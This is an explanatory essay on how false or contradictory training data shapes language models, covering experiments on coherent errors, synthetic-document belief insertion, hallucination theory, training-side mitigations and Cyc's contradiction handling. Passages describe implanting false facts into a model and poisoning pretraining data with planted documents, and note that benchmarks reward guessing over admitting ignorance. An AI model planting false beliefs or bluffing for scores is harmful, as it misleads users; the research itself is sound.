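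Coherent errors don't cancel out. If every picture of a wolf is labelled "husky", the wrong adjustments all point in the same direction. Peng and Jin report that such systematic mislabelling caused a catastrophic drop in an image classifier's accuracy, but random mislabelling did not. They also trained translation and summarization models on text in which half of the target sentences came from a partly trained model. Prediction loss rose by 31.5 percent for translation and 17.9 percent for summarization. They attribute the smaller rise in summarization to its much longer inputs, which narrow down what the correct output could be.

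### Krestnikov's test of contradictory answers

A wrong solution to an equation is harder to recognize than random tokens because it looks much like a right one. Krestnikov's main experiment tests such errors with a training text of 5,000 mathematical problems, each solved once correctly and once wrongly, so correct and wrong solutions are equally frequent. In one version of the text, the wrong solutions contain random errors. In the other, they follow a single false rule for each type of problem.

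A model that only reproduces the frequencies gives 50 percent of the probability to the correct solution and 50 percent to all the wrong ones together. With random errors, each problem has on average 12 possible wrong solutions, although only one of them occurs in the text. If a model spreads the wrong solutions' 50 percent evenly over all 12, each gets about 4 percent, and the correct solution is far more probable than any single wrong one even though the model gives correctness no advantage. Comparing the correct solution with just one wrong one would therefore be misleading, so Krestnikov adds up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that his program could have generated.

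| Weights in the model | Correct share, random errors | Correct share, one false rule | One-to-one wins for the correct solution, random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 71.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 84.1% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 89.2% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 87.4% |

With random errors, the largest of these models gave the correct solution 59.0 percent, nine points more than its frequency in the text. With a second collection of problems, made by a different program, a model of the same size gave it 59.4 percent. The one-to-one comparisons in the last column suggest a much larger advantage at every size.

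A model that has not learned its material well gives a lot of probability to solutions that never occurred in the text, so the low shares for the smaller models don't mean that these models favored errors. On a related set of problems without any false rule, the smallest model gave the correct solution only 64.1 percent of the probability, while the largest gave it 99.7 percent.

With a single false rule, the correct solution's share never exceeded 50 percent. It was slightly lower because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter text tends to get more probability. For solutions of equal length, the share was between 46.7 and 49.3 percent. When a correct rule and a false one are equally common and equally consistent, the model is in the same position as the learner with the red and white mushrooms.

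When Krestnikov made the false rule more common than the correct one, the models favored it. When 60 percent of solutions were false, the models gave the false solution a higher probability in 72 percent of pairs, and at 80 percent false, they did so in 90 percent of pairs. With random errors, correct solutions kept an advantage even when they were outnumbered. With four wrong solutions for each correct one, a model with 86 million weights gave the correct solution a probability of 36.1 percent, although only 20 percent of the solutions were correct.

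Krestnikov also had the models solve 500 new problems by choosing the most probable token at each step. At 86 million weights, the models trained with random errors got 52.8 percent right, and those trained with the false rule got 35.5 percent. When probability is spread over many different wrong solutions, the correct one can be the most probable even if its probability is below half. A builder can therefore reduce the harm from random errors by using the model's most probable answer instead of sampling answers according to their probability. This doesn't help against a false rule that is as common as the true one.

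The altered encyclopedia articles gave a similar result. After training on a mixture of true and coherently altered articles, models assigned a higher probability to the true paragraph in only 46 to 49 percent of pairs.

The models did favor the correct solution over one false rule, which adds a fixed number to the first multiplication in a problem and leaves the rest of the calculation correct. The model with 86 million weights gave the correct solution 55.6 percent of the probability, and the model with 3.5 million weights gave it 62.6 percent. Krestnikov has no tested explanation, so it isn't clear which false rules a model will learn fully and which only partly.

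Another experiment suggests that the predictability of errors matters. Krestnikov kept the list of possible wrong answers the same and varied only the method of choosing among them. When the choice was random, a model with 474 million weights assigned the correct solution a probability of 54.9 percent. This fell to 43.4 percent when one digit in the problem determined the wrong answer, a pattern the model could learn. Models with up to 3 billion weights gave similar results. The correct solution was still more probable than the particular wrong answer in the text, and the fall may only mean that the models became less confident.

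### What Krestnikov withdrew

The first version of Krestnikov's paper attributed the results to compression. A consistent set of answers takes less space than unrelated mistakes, so a model under pressure to store its text compactly should favor the consistent set, which is usually the true one. If this were right, models should resist a complicated false system more strongly than a simple one.

His evidence came from texts in which each wrong solution followed one of several false rules, chosen at random. With two rules instead of one, the correct solution won 79 percent of one-to-one comparisons, up from 47 percent. But its share of the total probability barely changed, from 47.9 to 47.8 percent. The apparent gain came from splitting the remaining probability between two wrong answers. A second experiment, with false rules that stored up to 64 different numbers, failed in the same way.

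Krestnikov has withdrawn the claims that more complicated falsehoods are easier to resist, that models give false rules more than their share, and that the advantage for correct answers appears at every size. Compression remains in the title, but he now treats it only as the idea that motivated the work.

The remaining results also need caution, because they come from a preprint by a single author and nearly all concern artificial mathematics problems. On the main set of problems, the advantage against random errors appears only in the largest of the four models. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, which also learn from much other text that could contradict a false rule. His small models had no such text. The results show that training doesn't automatically favor the truth, but they don't show how often a large model will adopt a coherent error.

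### How a false fact spreads through a large model

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, studied coherent errors in a model with broad knowledge, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They chose 24 false facts and trained the model further on each one separately. For each fact, they described a world in which it was true, with background, supporting reasons and consequences. A language model then wrote 40,000 documents that fit the description, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

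The claims ranged from plausible to absurd. Some concerned recent events, for example that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022. Others were technical and sounded reasonable, for example that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The most extreme contradicted basic science, for example that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square.

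To find out how far a false fact spread, the researchers gave the model tasks that involved it only indirectly. One false fact was that cakes normally bake at 450 °F (the usual temperature is 350 °F).

- In a practical task, the model had to write code for a smart oven.
- A question about consequences asked for temperature-related safety rules in a commercial bakery, without mentioning cakes.
- For a rough estimate, the model had to work out a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment, which depends on how long ovens last and so on how hot they run.

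A second language model judged whether each response fit the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous responses. Except for the most absurd facts, the trained model consistently used the false fact in practical tasks, and it also applied the fact to questions several steps removed from it. Even the false law of gravity changed its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. A single false fact can therefore affect conclusions in subjects where nobody would think to look for it. However, some of these consequences may have appeared in the training documents, because the descriptions included consequences of each fact.

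The false facts were also hard to correct. The model agreed with them only slightly less when told that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. When asked to find the mistakes in a text that contained the false fact, it usually missed that one. Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, argued against the false fact over four rounds of conversation and pointed out contradictions, but the trained model mostly kept to its position and often defended it with details from the training documents. In a smaller test on six facts, a different model that reasons at length before answering also kept to the false facts when it had more time to reason. A builder therefore can't expect a model to find its own coherent errors by reasoning for longer.

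Claims that contradict basic knowledge took hold much less firmly, though people would notice these errors anyway. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text. Its internal activity was also measurably different for such claims than for things it had learned normally. This is probably because much other text depends on the correct law, while little depends on the temperature at which cakes bake.

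Training on many kinds of document spread the false fact much more widely than training on paraphrases of the same description. A myth that people retell in their own words may therefore do more harm than one article copied thousands of times, but deduplication removes only the copies.

Slocum and colleagues compared this training with two simpler ways of inserting a false fact. Instructions at the start of a conversation could make the model use the fact in tasks, but when challenged it stopped using the fact much more readily than the trained model did. They also tried AlphaEdit, which directly changes selected weights to replace one association with another, such as 350 °F with 450 °F. It did poorly throughout. An edited model's answers often reflected one aspect or consequence of the false fact but otherwise stayed the same. Using AlphaEdit to replace a false fact with a true one would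 probably lead to the same problem.

These experiments used far more text for each false fact than supports most errors, and the model read it all after its main training. They show how deeply a model can absorb a coherent, well-supported error, but not how many documents that takes. Without the ordinary web pages and a marker at the start of each artificial document, the model also tended to mention the false fact in answers to unrelated questions.

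### Errors from error-free text

Even if a builder could remove every false statement from the training text, the model would still produce new ones. For example, in May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025).

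Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that predicts text well must sometimes produce falsehoods. Their proof compares writing with a simpler task, telling true statements from false ones. A program can avoid falsehoods by always answering "I don't know" or by only repeating sentences from error-free training text, but either program would be bad at predicting new text, which is the purpose of pre-training.

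Take a list of statements about birthdays, half of them true and half with a random wrong date. We can use a language model to sort the list by calling a statement true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Suppose the model knows the birthdays of 80 percent of the people and sorts those statements perfectly. For the other 20 percent, it gives all 365 dates the same low probability, so the test calls every date false. This is right for the false half of these statements and wrong for the true half, so 10 percent of the whole list ends up in the wrong class. Kalai and colleagues prove that

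```
share of false statements written  ≥  2 × share of statements sorted wrongly − corrections
```

The corrections are small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones and the model is *calibrated*, meaning roughly that its probabilities match how often things occur in the text. Here the result is 2 × 10% = 20%, which makes sense because the model has to guess the birthdays of 20% of the people, and 364 of 365 guesses are wrong.

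Pre-training tends to produce calibrated models. If a model assigned too much probability to a whole group of statements, scaling that probability down would reduce its prediction loss, so training would lower it. A model that never errs on such questions must therefore be badly calibrated.

To predict the error rate, the builder needs to know how many birthdays are missing from the text. Kalai and colleagues estimate this with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 percent of the birthday statements in a text are about people whose birthday appears only once, the next birthday statement from the same source has about a 20 percent chance of being about somebody new. The model may well have memorized the birthdays that appear once, but they indicate how many others never appear, and the model has to guess those. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a model that has only been pre-trained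 to be wrong about at least 20 percent of birthdays.

The exact theorem is weaker for small collections, because the estimate is uncertain. With a million birthday statements, 20 percent of them about people mentioned once, it guarantees only that a perfectly calibrated model will have an error rate of at least about 8 percent. With 100 million statements, that minimum rises to 18 percent.

The example also depends on several assumptions:

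- The facts have no pattern. Nobody can work out a birthday from a name, but a model that has never read what the capital of a country is can do better than chance by naming its largest city.
- People ask about birthdays in the same proportions as the text mentions them. If they ask mostly about celebrities, the error rate will be lower.
- Every date has only one possible format. With several, Kalai and colleagues expect more errors.
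- The training text is free of errors. Real text isn't, and the false statements in it can add to the total.

Some errors do not come from missing facts. Asked ten times to count the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 each time. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. Kalai and colleagues suspect that the two models had similar training data, in which case better text would not have helped DeepSeek-V3.

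The theorem covers models as they come out of pre-training, and developers can change them afterwards. A system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise answers "I don't know" would make no such errors. But most tests of language models discourage that answer, and nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined give it no credit. A wrong answer also scores zero, so a model that always guesses will score higher than one that answers "I don't know" when it lacks the answer, and developers who train for high scores will get models that guess.

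Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a penalty in each question. For example, the instructions could tell the model to answer only if it is more than 90 percent sure. A correct answer would earn one point, a wrong one would lose nine, and "I don't know" would score zero. At 90 percent certainty, answering gains nothing on average, since 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0. At 50 percent, it loses an average of four points per question.

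## Training methods that limit the harm of wrong data

A builder who can't find the remaining errors can still change how the model learns from them. The training software can label each text with its source, prepare the model before it trains on any text, give doubtful examples less weight, or change the order and proportions of the text. Most experiments on these methods used meaningless data or measured general exam scores, so there is much less evidence on how well they work against false statements.

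### Labelling text by source

Training data usually omits the addresses of web pages, so only the wording indicates whether a text comes from an encyclopedia or a joke site. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed in an artificial setting how much a label can help. They generated biographies of invented people and measured how many bits a model stored per weight. Each birth date had 67,200 possible values, which is about 16 bits. A model trained only on these biographies, with 100 exposures to each fact, stored about one bit per weight, so a date took up about 16 weights.

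They then filled seven eighths of the training text with biographies from a pool of 100 million other people, hardly any of whom appeared twice. Each useful fact still appeared 100 times in training, but the model's capacity for these facts fell by a factor of up to 20, so that storing one date took about 320 weights. When the researchers put the same special token in front of every useful biography, capacity fell only by a factor of 2, although nothing in the training explained what the token meant. When each labelled fact appeared 300 times, storing it took no more weights than it had with 100 appearances and none of the other biographies.

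The junk data in this experiment was useless but didn't contradict anything. The result shows that labels can protect a model's ability to store facts, but not that they make it less likely to accept false claims.

The obvious label for a real web page is its address. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the name of the website, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90 percent of training and left it out for the last 10 percent. They compared models with 1.6 billion weights on ten tests, including TruthfulQA, which consists of questions that many people answer with a popular misconception.

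| Training | Average of ten tests | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| 160 billion tokens, no labels | 55.7 | 35.2 |
| 160 billion tokens, website names | 56.7 | 38.5 |
| 240 billion tokens, no labels | 56.7 | 37.8 |

The labels helped as much as adding 50 percent more text. The gain on TruthfulQA is harder to interpret, because adding unlabelled text also produced most of it, and the researchers trained each model only once. *KoCo* (2026), which labels each text by source and role, also reports a significant improvement on TruthfulQA.

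The website names worked equally well when Gao and colleagues replaced each with a random string. The model apparently benefits from labels that show which documents belong together, whatever the group is called. However, the groups have to be fairly small. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that web addresses sped up training but that quality scores and broad subject labels did not. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that fine-grained quality scores did help, though combining them with addresses brought no further gain. Source labels have since been used to train released models. In the training data for *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), each text is preceded by its type, language, subject and source.

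A builder can also use the labels after training. When Gao and colleagues put the name of a trivia site before common-sense questions, their model answered 60.9 percent correctly, compared with 54.7 percent without a name and 53.6 percent with the name of a forum known for offensive posts.

### Whether a model learns which source to trust

Better exam scores don't show that a model believes a reliable source more than an unreliable one. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested for this preference directly in a model with 2.8 billion weights. They gave famous people meaningless aliases and trained the model in two stages.

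1. The model read definitions such as "xyz is Cleopatra", each marked with one of two random strings, along with questions and answers about the aliases. With the first string, the answers always fit the definition, so xyz was a queen. With the second, they never did.
2. The model read new definitions with both strings, but no questions about them.

Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions carried the reliable string. It had learned in the first stage how much to rely on each source in the second. The effect was small but held up over 20 runs, and it grew with the reliability of the string. It first became noticeable in models with a billion weights. *Taken out of context* (2023) reports a related result with two invented news sources that contradicted each other. The model learned to give the answers of the more reliable source, even when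 that source was right only 75 percent of the time.

The protection is incomplete, because the model also absorbed some of the definitions from the unreliable source, even though this slightly worsened its first-stage answers. In a more direct test, which asked for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions marked with a completely new string than on those marked with the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this. An explicit warning isn't enough either, since Slocum and colleagues found that marking documents as false weakened the model's belief only in the most absurd claims.

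Models can also learn to rely too heavily on labels. Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, trained models with 7 to 9 billion weights on multiple-choice questions where the note "Reward: 5" always appeared next to the right option. When they moved the note to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97 to 100 percent of the time. Without the note, the models got 72 to 78 percent of the questions right, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. Telling two of the models to ignore the note made almost no difference.

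The more reliable the note was in training, the more the model depended on it. On another set of questions, a model trained with a note that was right half the time chose a wrong option suggested by the note in only 5 percent of cases, compared with 95 percent for a model trained with a note that was always right. Jia and Wu labelled single answers, and labels on whole documents may work differently. If they work the same way, a model trained on Wikipedia articles that were almost always right would readily accept an invented first name for a German minister from Wikipedia. A builder can test for this by showing the model the same false statement under different source names.

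Adding website names to training documents is still an easy choice, because the addresses are already available and the method takes almost no extra computation. The last part of training should leave the names out, because a model that Gao and colleagues trained with names before every document scored only 50.3 on the ten tests when tested without them.

### Preparing the model before it reads any text

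In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) changed the model's starting point rather than its training text. They first trained the model for a few minutes on artificial sequences, then continued with normal pre-training. The sequences came from 1,000 small recurrent networks, which produce one token after another while keeping a running summary of what they have produced. The researchers set the networks' weights at random and never trained them. The output looks like gibberish, but each token depends on earlier ones, so the model has patterns to learn.

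During pre-training, the researchers replaced some of the text sequences with random tokens. These are the prediction losses on clean text for a model with 160 million weights, averaged over three runs.

| Sequences replaced | Normal start | Prepared start | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.627 | 3.603 | 0.024 |
| 10% | 3.659 | 3.628 | 0.031 |
| 30% | 3.719 | 3.681 | 0.038 |
| 50% | 3.818 | 3.761 | 0.057 |

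The preparation helps even without noise, and it helps more when there is more noise. The first and last rows show that replacing half of the sequences raised the loss by 0.191 with a normal start and by 0.158 with a prepared one, so the preparation removed about a sixth of the harm from the noise.

The gain was larger for a model with a billion weights, whose loss fell by 0.10 to 0.15. With 15 percent noise, the prepared model needed 49 percent less text to reach the final loss of the unprepared one. However, these models trained on only about 1.6 billion tokens, far fewer than the 20 billion suggested by the usual rule of 20 tokens per weight. Longer training may shrink the advantage. Doubling the small model's training reduced the difference at 50 percent noise from 0.057 to 0.031.

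Longer patterns seem to matter, because preparing the model with purely random tokens did almost nothing, and neither did sequences that copied only which two or three tokens tend to follow one another. Sequences from only one or ten networks brought little benefit, probably because the model learned the peculiarities of those networks. Prepared models also differed in *attention*, the share of influence that a model gives to each earlier token when it predicts the next one. Models with a normal start increasingly used random tokens to predict other random tokens. Prepared models did this even more at first, but soon did it much less.

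Guo and colleagues also tested real low-quality web text, such as bank directories and advertisements, and again found a larger gain than on cleaner text. They did not test false statements. A coherent falsehood contains the kind of longer pattern that the preparation helps a model learn, so there is no reason to expect the preparation to protect against it. The preparation takes so little computation that a builder with noisy text can try it on a small model first.

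### Letting doubtful examples count less

In normal training every token counts equally. A builder can instead multiply the adjustment from each example by a factor between 0 and 1. (Researchers call this factor a weight, but it is unrelated to the weights inside the model.) One simple choice is p, the probability the model already gives to the answer in the text. With the usual loss, −ln p, an example pushes the model towards that answer with a strength of 1 − p, so surprising examples push hardest. With the factor, the strength becomes p × (1 − p).

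Suppose a partly trained model gives Canberra a probability of 60 percent as the capital of Australia, Sydney 35 percent, and Canterbury 1 percent.

| Answer in the passage | Probability p | Normal push, 1 − p | Push with factor, p × (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra (correct) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Canterbury (a slip) | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Sydney (a common mistake) | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.23 |

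The factor reduces the slip's effect on the model from about two and a half times that of a correct passage to only about a twenty-fourth of it. But a passage with the common mistake still has almost as much effect as a correct one, because the model has already learned to predict that mistake.

A *robust loss* achieves this without a separate factor by limiting how much a single example can matter. The usual loss, −ln p, has no upper limit. It is 4.6 at a probability of 1 percent and 9.2 at 0.01 percent. A loss of 1 − p never exceeds 1, and it produces the same push, p × (1 − p).

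This method can make a coherent error worse if training continues for long enough. If 60 percent of the passages name Sydney and 40 percent Canberra, normal training brings the model to about those probabilities. With the factor, the more common answer gains an advantage that grows as its probability rises. In the simple case of a single question, Sydney ends up with nearly all the probability. If Canberra were the more common answer, the same process would remove Sydney.

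The method also slows the learning of new knowledge. The losses in Choi's experiment correspond to a typical probability of 11 percent for real discoveries and 29 percent for familiar facts, so a factor of this kind would give the discoveries less than half the weight of the familiar facts. At the start of training, when everything is improbable, the model would hardly learn at all. The method therefore suits a model that already knows the subject well and is learning from text with unrelated mistakes.

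Other methods get the factor from outside the model. *MuCPT* (2025), which used text about music, trained a separate model on selected good documents and reduced the influence of tokens to which that model assigned a low probability. *DataFlex* (2026) describes an older method that compares each example with a small trusted set and reduces the example's influence if the two push the model in different directions. This comparison could catch a coherent error, but only if the trusted set covers the subject and doesn't contain the same error.

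*Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning* (2025) gives some evidence that an outside standard works. When each example's influence was adjusted, a model trained on a deliberately corrupted collection did almost as well on a reasoning test as one trained on the original. Builders should check what a ready-made method does before using it, though, because *DataFlex* also lists methods that give difficult examples more influence, which can speed up learning from clean text but would strengthen random errors. *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026) warns that noisy tokens often occur where neither the model's probability for the token nor its general uncertainty is a reliable guide.

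If the builder knows how often each mistake occurs, the training loss can correct for it. Suppose an audit shows that 30 percent of the passages that should name Canberra name Sydney instead. The software applies this error rate to the model's prediction of the truth and compares the result with the actual text. If the model gives Canberra a probability of 100 percent, the adjusted prediction is 70 percent Canberra and 30 percent Sydney. This matches the rates in the text, so training no longer pushes the model towards Sydney.

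*Logits are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models* (2025) applies this correction to language models. It builds on a proof that, with the correction, the best model for the faulty data is also the best model for clean data. The proof covers coherent errors too, but only if the error rates used are right. If the real rate in the example were 50 percent, the model would learn to give Canberra a probability of 71 percent, since 0.7 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5. An audit can provide these rates for a few important questions, but hardly for everything in a foundation.

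### Ending on better or newer text

Developers often save their best text for the end of training, so that nothing worse comes after it. The last part of training can change a model a lot. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, leaving out website names for only the final tenth of training raised the score on tests without names from 50.3 to 56.7. Spreading the same share of unlabelled text over the whole of training gave 56.4, so the order added only 0.3 points. Nobody seems to have measured whether a model that ends on more accurate text treats fewer falsehoods as true.

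Ending training on newer text is a natural way to correct outdated facts, but it can make the model forget what was true earlier. *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) describes further training of Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion weights, on facts that change, such as who coaches the football club Tottenham Hotspur. Part of the new text gave recent answers without a year, and another part repeated older material to preserve it. The repetition protected only the facts it covered. On the others, the model lost about 25 percent of the earlier years' answers that it had previously got right.

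An answer that was right in 2019 stays correct if the model connects it with 2019. *MAPLE* (2026), a study of location labels on news text, suggests using publication dates as labels in the same way. A date alone may not be enough, though. *Engram Injection* (2026) reports a small test with 25 changed facts, in which a model with a time signal scored only 0.38 out of 1 for preferring the new value after the change. Adding a loss that required a clear gap between the old and new values raised the score to about 0.8.

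*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) followed the further training with training on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. This raised accuracy on old facts for their own period from 0.782 to 0.954. With the usual way of training on such pairs, the overall score fell to 0.738, lower than before the training on pairs. Most pairs differed only in style, so lowering the probability of the rejected answer also weakened the fact it contained. A builder who uses this method therefore has to test old and new answers separately.

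### Diluting errors with correct statements

If false statements on a subject are too numerous or varied to find, the builder can add correct ones. With 100 false passages, adding 900 correct ones reduces the false share to 10 percent, but reducing it to 1 percent takes 9,900. Adding correct statements should help even when the errors are consistent with each other, since Krestnikov's models favored whichever of two consistent rules was more common.

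The added text has to be about the same facts, because more text on other subjects offers little protection against even a few planted documents. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes how attackers can place such documents on other people's websites.

Useful facts also have to appear often enough. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, unlabelled junk cut the model's capacity to store useful facts by a factor of 20 when each fact appeared 100 times, but only by a factor of 3 at 300 times and 1.3 at 1,000 times. To state each fact that often, *AFCS* (2026) generates varied training text from single facts. With the same amount of text, this gave better results than generating text about a whole person or thing. The paper did not test the method against false versions of the facts.

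Repetition also works for falsehoods. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) gave 13 models conflicting statements in their instructions and found that the models preferred statements from governments and newspapers to those from individuals and social media. Repeating the statement from the less credible source was enough to reverse this preference. The experiment didn't involve training, but it shows why dilution depends on the builder being right about which claims are false. In 1982, for example, a builder who wanted to correct the claim that bacteria cause ulcers would have added 900 passages about stress, although the claim was later shown to be right.

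The table sets out the evidence on each method. "Expected" marks a conclusion from the way the method works, without a direct measurement.

| Method | Random errors | Coherent errors | Outdated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source labels | Protect storage from junk; small shift towards reliable sources | Somewhat better TruthfulQA scores, partly matched by using more text | Dates alone work unreliably; better with extra training on old and new answers |
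| Synthetic pre-pre-training | Small to moderate gain against random tokens; no evidence found for false statements | No evidence found | No evidence found |
| Lower influence for surprising text, robust losses | Expected to help once the model knows the subject | Expected to help little, and to do harm where the error is more common | No evidence found; new answers may count too little |
| Factors from a trusted set | Nearly as good as clean data in one test on corrupted examples | Expected to help only where the set covers the subject correctly | No evidence found |
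| Loss corrected for known error rates | Proven to help if the rates are right | Proven to help if the rates are right | No evidence found |
| Better or newer text last | No evidence found | No evidence found | Teaches recent answers but can erase older ones |
| More correct statements | More repetition offsets junk | The more common version wins in small models | No evidence found |

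## Storing explicit knowledge that may be wrong or contradictory

Training stores a model's knowledge in its weights, where nobody can look up a single fact and correct it. Many programs therefore also keep explicit statements, such as a database of facts or notes that the system writes for itself. People can read these statements one at a time. But if a program applies ordinary logic to them, a single contradiction can let it prove anything.

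### How one contradiction proves everything

Suppose a household assistant has found on a website that the bakery opens on Sundays, and on a notice in the bakery's window that it doesn't. The assistant has stored both statements. Three lines are enough to derive something absurd:

```
1. The bakery opens on Sundays.                       from the website
2. The bakery opens on Sundays, or whales can fly.    follows from 1
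3. Whales can fly.                                    follows from 2 and the notice
```

Line 2 is true whenever line 1 is, because a statement of the form "A or B" needs only one true part. The notice then rules out the first part, which leaves the second. The same steps would prove any other statement, such as that whales can't fly or that a cake contains no nuts. Logicians call this the *principle of explosion*. It holds in classical logic and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996), in most standard alternatives too.

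In *CYC: A Case Study in Ontological Engineering*, B. Jack Copeland (1997) explains why logicians accept that any conclusion follows from contradictory premises. A conclusion follows from premises if there is no possible situation in which the premises are all true and the conclusion is false. Contradictory premises are never all true, so no such situation exists for any conclusion.

A program can run into this problem without forming an odd sentence like line 2. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes how a logical program might work out whether a parent is smiling while a daughter takes her first step. The program assumes that the parent isn't smiling and combines this with rules such as "People love their children" until it reaches a contradiction. It then rejects the assumption. But if the store already contains a contradiction about a bakery,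 the program may find that contradiction and reject the assumption because of it. A builder can largely prevent this by having the program accept only contradictions that the assumption helped produce.

Removing all contradictions beforehand isn't realistic. A store of 860,000 statements has about 370 billion pairs to compare, and comparing every pair would still miss some contradictions. "Every shop closes on Sunday", "The bakery is a shop" and "The bakery opens on Sundays" can't all be true, but any two of them can. A builder therefore needs a way to store contradictions without letting them do much damage.

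### How Cyc gave up certainty numbers

The editors of Cyc, the handwritten database of common sense, first tried to handle doubtful statements with numbers. According to Lenat, each assertion had a certainty factor, such as 0.99982 for a statement that is nearly always true. When two rules conflicted, the program could follow the one with the higher number.

The numbers caused trouble because people made them up. Suppose one editor writes 0.95 for a rule with rare exceptions, and another writes 0.99 for a rule with just as many. The program will always choose the second rule over the first, although the difference reflects only the editors' habits. An editor can fix a wrong result by raising the first number to 0.991, but this also reverses the outcome wherever that rule conflicts with another rule whose number lies between 0.95 and 0.991. Lenat reports that builders of such systems ended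 up adjusting the fourth and fifth decimal places to make one rule slightly override another. This became unmanageable with dozens of people inventing numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules.

Cyc's editors replaced the numbers with a simpler scheme, keeping them only where real statistics were available. Cyc now treats every assertion as true by default, and editors can state directly that one assertion is less likely than another. To answer a question, Cyc collects arguments for and against each possible answer and applies rules for choosing between them. Lenat and Marcus give the example of Fred, a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. Most Spaniards speak mainly Spanish at home, but in the example most people in Vitoria speak mainly Basque. Cyc prefers the more specific argument and concludes that Fred speaks Basque.

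### Separate contexts for conflicting statements

Cyc's editors also divided the store into *contexts*, which they call microtheories. A context is a set of statements that share assumptions and that the program uses together. Statements within one context should be consistent, but those in different contexts may contradict one another. At first, the editors had put all statements into one pool and worded each one to hold as widely as possible.

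In one of Cyc's contexts, for example, you can usually see people's noses, but in the context of total darkness you can't see anything. The first statement assumes that there is enough light, and Cyc has to include this assumption when it uses the statement in another context. The assumption is false in total darkness, so Cyc never uses both statements in the same argument. Similarly, Cyc can name several Jedi in the context of *Star Wars* and answer that there are none in the context of the real world.

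Contexts also save a lot of writing. For example, statements in the context for 2023 don't each have to begin with "In the year 2023". Cyc can also reason about the contexts themselves. The context for Canadian professional hockey is a special case of those for hockey, professional sport and the real world, so it shares their assumptions. Cyc had about 10,000 named contexts by 2023, up from hundreds in 1995.

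A contradiction can even be useful with this arrangement. When an editor enters a new statement, a tool shows any existing statements that seem to conflict with it. The editor then works out when each one holds. In the bakery example, the website might give the summer hours and the notice the winter hours. Putting the statements in separate contexts would preserve both and make each more accurate.

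Contexts help less if the website is wrong. The editor could still put the website's information in one context and the notice's in another. This would prevent the proof about whales, but it wouldn't help the assistant decide whether to send someone out for bread on Sunday.

### Copeland's objection

Copeland thought that Cyc would remain dangerous. When the program finds a contradiction, it tries to find and withdraw a doubtful premise behind it, but it often can't identify which one to withdraw. It can also compare the two arguments that led to the contradiction and keep the better one, but Copeland considered its criteria for this weak. One criterion is to choose the argument with fewer steps, but any conclusion can be derived from a contradiction in only two steps.

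If neither method works, Copeland sees three options. The program can stop and wait for a person, set aside every statement involved in the contradiction, or carry on. Setting the statements aside may disable a large part of the store if many others depend on them. Lenat and a colleague, Edward Feigenbaum, had recommended something like the third option in 1991. They compared the store to a large building on independent supports, which can survive damage to one of them. Copeland calls this "quicksand" because Cyc is a single system. A conclusion from one part is available to all the others, so a contradiction in one part could eventually make the program answer yes to everything, a danger he illustrates with missile systems.

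Cyc's current design answers part of this objection. A conclusion can move from one context to another only if its assumptions move with it. Cyc has also replaced its general method for proving things with more than 1,100 specialized programs, each for one kind of problem. One follows chains of location to establish quickly that Austin is in the Milky Way. Another solves quadratic equations. Programs like these don't need to form the sentence "The bakery opens on Sundays, or whales can fly", so the two-step proof never starts.

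This protection seems to be partly an accident. Lenat and Marcus report that Cyc's general prover, used as a last resort, ran out of time on more than a million queries in a row. The developers switched it off around 2013 because it was useless, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster. Because Cyc relies on specialized programs, it can miss conclusions that do follow from its statements. Some combination of the 1,100 programs might also reproduce the problem, and this account of Cyc comes from its founder.

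Copeland's worry about spreading damage still holds in a milder form. If two statements contradict each other, at least one is false, and ordinary reasoning from a false statement can lead to false conclusions. An assistant that believes every shop closes on Sunday will be wrong about some shops, even if it never draws conclusions about unrelated subjects.

### Logics without explosion

A builder who wants a guarantee has to change the rules of inference. In a *paraconsistent* logic, a contradiction doesn't imply every other statement. The best-known one for databases comes from the philosopher Nuel Belnap, who designed it in the 1970s for a computer that answers questions from stored information. *How a computer might think* (2026), which extends his work, notes that such a computer might hold contradictions because its data comes from several sources or because somebody made a mistake entering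 it.

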